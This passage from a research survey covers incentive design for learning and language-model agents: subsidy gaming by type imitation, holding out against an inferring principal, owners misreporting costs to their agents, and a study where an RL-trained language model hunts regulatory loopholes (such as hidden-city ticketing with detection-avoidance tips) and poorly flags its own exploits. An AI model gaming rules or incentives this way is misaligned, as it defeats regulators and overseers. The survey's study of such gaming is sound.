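A simulation based on travel choices in London tested the argument with three types of agent, one each preferring cycling, public transport and driving. The subsidies were £0, £0.10 and £0.90. Imitating another type left an agent worse off when the regulator learned from choices, but better off when the regulator believed reports. However, the printed parameters make the other two types more likely to cycle than the cycling type. This contradicts the model, so the simulation is weaker evidence than the proof.

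The proof also assumes that an imitator copies one type consistently and doesn't plan ahead. Araldo and colleagues exclude strategies learned by reinforcement learning, arguing that people don't optimise in such complex ways. An artificial agent might learn such a strategy, for instance imitating a driver until the subsidy rises, then cycling more often until the regulator begins to notice.

### When the designer has to infer rewards

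A designer may not know what a recipient earns from each option, and the recipient may still be finding out. Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023), in *When the Agent Learns Too*, study a principal that sees only its own past offers and the agent's choices. It looks for rewards that would make those choices sensible, by minimising

$$\sum_\tau \max_a \left[(s_a + \pi_{\tau,a}) - (s_{v_\tau} + \pi_{\tau,v_\tau})\right]$$

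Here $s_a$ is the estimated reward of option $a$, $\pi_{\tau,a}$ is the incentive offered for it in round $\tau$, and $v_\tau$ is the option the agent chose. A term is zero if the chosen option looks best, and otherwise equals the amount by which another option looks better. Only differences between rewards matter, so the principal can set one estimated reward to zero.

In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gives the agent 1 more reward than cooperating, but the principal doesn't know this. Suppose the agent defects when offered 0.6 or 0.8 for cooperating, and cooperates when offered 1.1 or 1.5. The principal can infer that the difference is between 0.8 and 1.1. If the agent is still learning and mistakenly refuses 1.3, the estimate rises to between 1.1 and 1.3, but further correct choices bring it back down.

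Dogan and colleagues prove that the estimate converges on the true differences if the agent makes mistakes less and less often, as ordinary learning algorithms do. The principal sometimes makes random offers to learn more and otherwise uses its current estimate. Its average loss per round tends to zero, compared with a principal that knows all the expected rewards.

An agent can defeat this method, like Helou's, by holding out, for example by refusing every offer below 1.8. Each refusal of an offer between 1 and 1.8 is a mistake according to the agent's true rewards, and these mistakes never become rarer. The estimate would settle near 1.8, and the principal would overpay by about 0.8 in every round. Dogan and colleagues assume that the agent neither knows nor tries to learn how the principal works.

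An owner can game the rules through an agent that isn't strategic by giving it false information. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies owners who enter their costs or preferences into learning agents that then play on their behalf. The agents minimise regret, meaning that over time they do about as well as the best single action would have done against the others' play. An owner can benefit from a false report because it can change how the other agents learn to respond.

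In one example, two firms make the same product at a cost of 1/2 per unit, and the price is 1 minus the total quantity they produce. If firm 1 tells its agent that a unit costs only 3/8, the agent produces more, and firm 2's agent responds by producing less. The firms' profits, calculated with their true costs, are:

| Costs reported to the agents | Firm 1 | Firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both report 1/2, the true cost | 0.028 | 0.028 |
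| Firm 1 reports 3/8, firm 2 reports 1/2 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Both report 2/5 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

The last row is the equilibrium between the owners. Each has reason to misreport, but both end up worse off than if they had told the truth, so they face a social dilemma of their own. In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples, however, misreporting leaves both owners better off.

A similar false report would mislead the principal that Dogan and colleagues describe. An owner could tell its agent that cooperating costs 1.8 instead of 1. The agent would then refuse any smaller payment because accepting it would lower its reward, and it would make fewer mistakes by that measure as it learned. The estimator would work as intended but converge on the false figure. The owner's main risk is claiming too much. If cooperation is worth 2 to the principal, a claimed cost of 2.1 would end the payments and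 the owner would lose its potential profit.

### Loopholes in written rules

Recipients can also look for gaps in the rules themselves. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to score well under written regulations, without telling it to look for loopholes. The model sees the regulation and how outcomes are scored, then writes a plan. A second language model translates the plan into actions from a fixed list, works out their consequences and calculates a score. When a plan exploits a loophole, the system adds a patch that forbids the loophole, and later plans that violate the patch earn nothing.

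Of the 72 environments, 32 are real regulations from which Liu and colleagues removed amendments that had closed known loopholes. Another 20 are invented regulations with planted loopholes, and the last 20 are versions of these set in fictional worlds. Recall is the percentage of known patches for which a method found a matching loophole. All methods could produce the same number of plans.

| Method | Historical | Invented | Fictional |
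|---|---|---|---|
| One batch of plans, no training | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 |
| Repeated prompting with patches | 42.8 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| Evolutionary search | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 |

Reinforcement learning had the highest recall only on the historical rules, where 91 per cent of the strategies it found matched a known patch, compared with 84 per cent for the single batch without training. But that batch already found more than half of the historical loopholes, so most of the ability seems to come from what the model knew beforehand. It may have read the news reports and policy documents that describe these loopholes.

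One environment rewards a traveller for reaching a destination cheaply. The trained model suggested hidden-city ticketing, which means buying a ticket to a further city and getting off at the stopover. It also advised carrying hand luggage and not linking the booking to a frequent-flyer account, so that the airline would be less likely to interfere. The plan matched nine of the ten amendments that had been removed.

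When Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 to 100 iterations in five of the historical environments, the model kept finding loopholes until the end despite the patches, although the best scores usually came early. Many patches banned a particular form of an exploit without removing its cause, so later plans often used the same mechanism while complying with the patches' wording. Making penalties up to 20 times as large delayed the first successful loophole but hardly reduced the number found.

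This resembles incentive design because a learner maximises a reward set by rules, and the rules change in response. But with only one learner, there are no other agents whose cooperation the rules could sustain or whose losses count. The patches add prohibitions without changing the reward for the outcome, whereas a planner such as the one in *The AI Economist* can change the reward directly. The model also reads the rules and writes a whole plan at once, while an agent in Cleanup discovers an incentive by acting and receiving it. The results are therefore better evidence about how learners search written rules than about how a group of agents would respond to a learned incentive function.

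### What limits gaming

A designer can make gaming more difficult by rewarding conduct or outcomes that are hard to fake. The London simulation compares this directly with rewarding agents based on reports, and imitation was beneficial only when the regulator relied on reports. Evidence on rewarding outcomes instead of proxies is less direct. In Cleanup, LIO's harvester came to reward cleaning shots that missed, whereas a reward for waste removed, as in the contracts of Christoffersen and colleagues, would give nothing for a miss.

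Agents can still game incentives based on outcomes. In the simulated economy, income was an outcome that agents couldn't hide, but they could choose the period in which it counted. In the two-period example with falling rates, a tax on total income, with the 50 per cent rate applying to the first 200 coins, would take 100 coins however the agent timed its earnings. Outcomes can also depend on several agents, so a payment for a clean river would reward agents that never cleaned it unless the designer could tell who had done the work.

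Adapting the rules has had mixed results. The planner in *The AI Economist* learned alongside the agents, so its tax rates took their income shifting into account, and it achieved higher welfare than the Saez tax. But the Saez tax also adapted to observed incomes, and agents gamed both. The fixed progressive schedule gave them no reason to shift income, so the shape of the schedule mattered more for preventing this gaming than whether it adapted. A planner that optimises welfare after agents have responded can change the reward that makes a loophole worth using, which gives it an advantage over one that patches each loophole separately. But a rule that adapts to each recipient's behaviour also gives recipients a reason to distort that behaviour, as the imitation of types shows.

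Auditing could catch some of what remains. Liu and colleagues suggest training a model against a proposed rule to find loopholes before the rule takes effect. The recall of 61 per cent on historical rules supports using this method to generate warnings, but experts would have to check them and the search would miss many loopholes. Self-auditing was less effective. When the researchers asked the trained model whether its strategies were exploitative, it flagged only 37 per cent of the loopholes it had found. It did better when a plan contained explicit legal or ethical language, and often missed loopholes that relied on unclear procedures or on how several institutions interact. Liu and colleagues also recommend independent review and monitoring of actual outcomes, but did not test either.

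## Incentives among language-model agents

Agents built on large language models can face the same dilemmas, but incentives affect them differently. In LIO and related methods, a payment changes the recipient's behaviour by changing its next weight update. A deployed language model has the policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid c)$, where the weights $\theta$ usually stay fixed and $c$ is the context, the text the model reads before it acts. When the weights are fixed, a payment can change the model's behaviour only by changing that text.

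An LIO agent would not learn how to reward a recipient whose weights never change. It calculates the benefit of a reward from how that reward changes the recipient's weights, so only the penalty for giving the reward would remain.

A language model's context can state the rule for a payment or record what earlier moves earned. From a one-sentence rule, the model may immediately work out that a payment of 1.5 makes cooperation worthwhile in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while a policy-gradient agent needs many episodes to learn this. But the model must also have the goal of earning the payment. Its owner can set that goal by instructing it to earn as much as possible, which partly answers the LIO reviewer's question about what the currency would be outside a simulation. If the model instead cooperates or defects out of habit, a possibility that *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) investigates,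 a payment may have no effect.

Developers can still use weight updates before deployment, as Garcia Segura and colleagues did with small language models.

### Four mechanisms compared

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four ways to sustain cooperation among language models, each instructed to maximise its own points:

- Under repetition, the same players meet again, with an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one.
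- Under reputation, players change partners every round but can see how a new partner behaved before. A longer version also shows how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- Under mediation, a player can hand its move to a mediator, which follows a published rule based on how many players have done so.
- Under a contract, players agree on zero-sum payments that depend on their actions.

In all four underlying games, the players each move once, simultaneously. One is the standard Prisoner's Dilemma with 3 added to every reward. In a three-player public goods game, a contribution of 1 returns 0.5 to every player. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers gain by undercutting each other. In the Trust Game, an investor gives money to a partner who can keep the proceeds.

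The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the small open model Qwen3-30B, GPT-4o, and Gemini 3 Flash, which was tested with and without a reasoning stage before the answer. GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and the others from 2025. Together they made over 50,000 decisions. The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

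| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, longer history | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which users switch to the models that earn most. All models start with equal shares of the population. In each of 1,000 steps, the share $p_m$ of model $m$ changes to

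$$p_m \leftarrow \frac{p_m\, e^{0.1\,u_m}}{\sum_k p_k\, e^{0.1\,u_k}}$$

where $u_m$ is the model's average payoff against the current population. An incentive can thus change how a population behaves even if no model changes its weights. Tewolde and colleagues did not run this simulation for reputation, because partners change every round.

Without a mechanism, the newer models nearly always defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed about 20 per cent of the time. Selection then removed the more cooperative models.

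Repetition worked fairly well and needs no outside enforcement. With an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one, a player can expect four more rounds. If a partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma would respond to one defection by defecting forever, defecting gains 1 immediately but loses 1 in each of those four rounds. Chances of 70 and 90 per cent gave similar results, which is reasonable because cooperating with such a partner is worthwhile whenever the chance exceeds 50 per cent.

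Reputation was much less effective. Models defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history, so a good record brought no reward. More information about the past reduced cooperation further, perhaps because the models handled long histories poorly.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that mediation and contracts can sustain cooperation in equilibrium, as can repetition and the longer version of reputation if further rounds are likely enough. But universal defection remains an equilibrium, so the theory doesn't predict which mechanism will work best with actual models.

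### Why contracts did best

Each model first proposes a contract. The players then vote on the proposals, and the winner takes effect only if they all sign it. A contract sets a whole number $x(a)$ for each action $a$, which the other players pay to whoever takes that action. If the number is negative, that player pays the others. With $n$ players, player $i$ receives

$$r_i' = r_i + x(a_i) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} x(a_j)$$

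In the Prisoner's Dilemma, $x(C) - x(D)$ must exceed the usual gap of 1, so the smallest difference that makes cooperating strictly better is 2. In the public goods game, a difference of 1 is enough, because contributing lowers a player's payoff by only 0.5 after its own return. In the Trust Game, the difference must be at least 10, because the partner gains 10 by keeping the proceeds of a full investment.

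The models' proposals made cooperation at least as good as any other action whatever the other players did, and better in some situations. They met this standard in 94 per cent of cases in the public goods game and 81 per cent in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Qwen's proposals in the Prisoner's Dilemma made mutual cooperation an equilibrium but did not meet the standard. A difference of exactly 1 would have the same result. In the Trust Game, Claude's proposals met the standard in 83 per cent of cases and the other models' proposals in 50 to 67 per cent.

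Because players voted on the proposed contracts, one good proposal was often enough. In most games, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time, and all players signed the winning contract even more often. A language model can predict the effect of a simple contract from its terms, whereas the learning agents of Christoffersen and colleagues had to practise under contracts before they could tell which ones to sign. Mediation did slightly worse than contracts, mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to use a good mediator, and the difference disappeared once selection had made those two models rarer.

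The average of 0.80 includes large transfers between the models. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. In the public goods game, Claude earned 0.85 points per game, less than the 1 it would have earned if everyone had defected. The three runs differed so much that one of them may account for this loss.

These are also easy conditions for a contract. The prompt lists every payoff, the environment enforces the payments, and the contract only has to cover two to four actions. In Cleanup, the agents would have to define which behaviour earns a payment and detect whether it happened. Tewolde and colleagues leave sequential social dilemmas and gifts to future work.

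### Paying and punishing one another

Evidence on peer incentives is more mixed. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), groups of seven identical models played 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each agent received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to contribute. The game multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally. Before contributing, agents chose whether to join an institution whose members could spend up to 20 further tokens rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent gave the recipient 1 token or took away 3.

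Llama 3.3 contributed 18.7 tokens on average, DeepSeek-V3 14.3 and GPT-4o 13.7. All three nearly always joined the institution and used it almost entirely for rewards. People in an earlier version of the experiment had contributed 18.3 tokens but punished more often than they rewarded. The reasoning models contributed less. OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 5.4 tokens, and it contributed a quarter of the endowment or less in 69 per cent of its choices.

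It is hard to say how much of this cooperation was due to the rewards. The three most consistent members of the institution chose it more than 97 per cent of the time, so there is little evidence of how they would have behaved without it. Some sanctions were wasteful. At its highest reasoning setting, o3-mini contributed 12.6 tokens but ended each round with only 37.0, less than the 40 it would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Punishments probably caused the loss, because each one removes 4 tokens in total.

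Sanctions seemed more effective in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), where agents followed assigned strategies and could later adopt others. When the prompts specified large punishments, the whole population moved to cooperative strategies. When the prompts let the language model choose the size of the punishments, defectors took over by the second iteration, perhaps because the punishments were too small to outweigh the gain from defecting. This supports stating the size of an incentive explicitly, but the experiment is a weaker test of what models do on their own because the agents were assigned strategies.

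### The punishment stage that lowered contributions

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that punishment failed altogether. Four players each received 20 tokens in each of ten rounds, and each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every player. In one condition, players could then spend 1 token to remove 3 from another player. An agent gains 12 tokens by keeping all 20 instead of contributing them, so five punishment tokens are enough to make keeping them unprofitable.

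In human experiments, a punishment stage raised final-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5 (2024), from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the punishment stage lowered their final contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

Contributions may have fallen partly because the models punished the wrong agents. Three of the mid-sized models punished high contributors more than low contributors, though the largest model did the reverse. Past punishments didn't predict whom an agent punished next, so retaliation doesn't explain the pattern. Calling the sanction a "fee" or a "deduction" had no consistent effect, so Teo attributes the fall in contributions to the sanction's economic cost rather than its name.

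Teo has a separate explanation for why contributions stayed flat or rose over the ten rounds, whereas people's contributions usually fall. In level-k theory, a level-0 player chooses without strategy, a level-1 player makes the best response to level-0 players, and so on. Teo argues that a language model retrieves a level that fits the type of game and keeps it, instead of updating its beliefs as others act. The largest model did respond when a single prompt stated how much the others would contribute, giving 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token from them.

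A simpler explanation may be that punishment failed because the agents weren't told they could be fined. Teo describes the printed prompts as complete, and none of those for choosing a contribution mentions punishment. If they are complete, the agents could have inferred the fines only from lower earnings in the record of earlier rounds, provided that record included fines. The experiment would then show only that punishment fails when agents aren't told about it.

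The measurements are also uncertain. The program that read the models' answers recorded any it couldn't read as zero punishment, and the tendency to punish high contributors varied with model size and wording.

### What may not hold for newer models

In 2025, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues linked free-riding to reasoning models, but that conclusion already looks dated, because Tewolde and colleagues found that newer models defected with or without reasoning. The earlier experiment also gave the models no goal, whereas the later one told them to maximise their own points. This difference isn't the whole explanation, because GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time under the later instruction.

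The failures of GPT-4o and the small Qwen models are probably the least likely to last. They include poor contract proposals, punishment of contributors and reluctance to use a helpful mediator. Teo also found that Qwen kept contributing when the prompt announced the final round, but cites a separate benchmark in which stronger models defected at that point. The static account may therefore apply only to weaker models.

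The success of contracts seems more likely to carry over, because it depended on models recognising which action earned the most, and the stronger models usually did. But a stronger model might also propose terms that favour itself, or exploit gaps in a longer contract as trained models have exploited gaps in written regulations.

Human experiments remain a poor guide to how models will respond to incentives. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where people cooperate 20 to 50 per cent of the time. Every model either cooperated far more often than that or not at all. Payments are unlikely to have the same effect on a group that already cooperates as on one that always defects.

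### Programs written by a language model

A language model can also write a policy for other agents to follow. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from early 2026, wrote Python programs for Gathering and Cleanup. All ten agents ran the same program, and the model revised it three times using feedback from test episodes. In one condition, the feedback was the previous program and the average reward per agent. In the other, it also included efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, each with a definition. In both conditions, the goal was to maximise reward per agent.

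The table gives the group's total reward per step, averaged over three runs.

| Game and model | First program | Reward only | Reward and social measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup, Claude | −1.01 | 1.14 | 1.37 |
| Cleanup, Gemini | 0.45 | 1.79 | 2.75 |
| Gathering, Claude | 1.85 | 3.47 | 3.53 |
| Gathering, Gemini | 3.71 | 4.58 | 4.59 |

The extra measures helped most in Cleanup, where having too few cleaners can produce the same average reward as having too many. Sustainability falls when too few agents clean, because the orchard runs out of apples, and equality falls when too many do, because a large group gives up reward for the harvesters' benefit. The measures therefore show whether the program should send more agents to clean or fewer. Given these measures, the model wrote programs that sent more agents to clean as pollution rose, whereas one program written with reward alone allowed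 only four fixed agents to clean. Equality under Gemini rose from 0.13 to 0.54, but the ranges of results overlapped, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

In Gathering, one program written with the extra measures assigned each agent the apples closest to it and never fired the beam. A program written with reward alone also divided the map but wasted moves on fighting, though the best scores with and without the extra measures hardly differed.

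Trained agents did much worse than the written programs, with a total reward per step of 0.77 in Gathering and −0.16 in Cleanup, even though their reward included a share of the group's average. But these agents used a simple form of Q-learning with hand-picked features and only 1,000 training episodes, while the programs could read the full state of the game and call ready-made path-finding functions. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the programs would outperform LIO, MATE or a learned incentive designer. Models with this much access could also find ways to corrupt the environment.

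The shared program also removes most of the social dilemma, because maximising the average reward also maximises social welfare. A test of incentives would need to give each agent its own program, written to maximise that agent's reward alone, with the option of transferring reward to the others.
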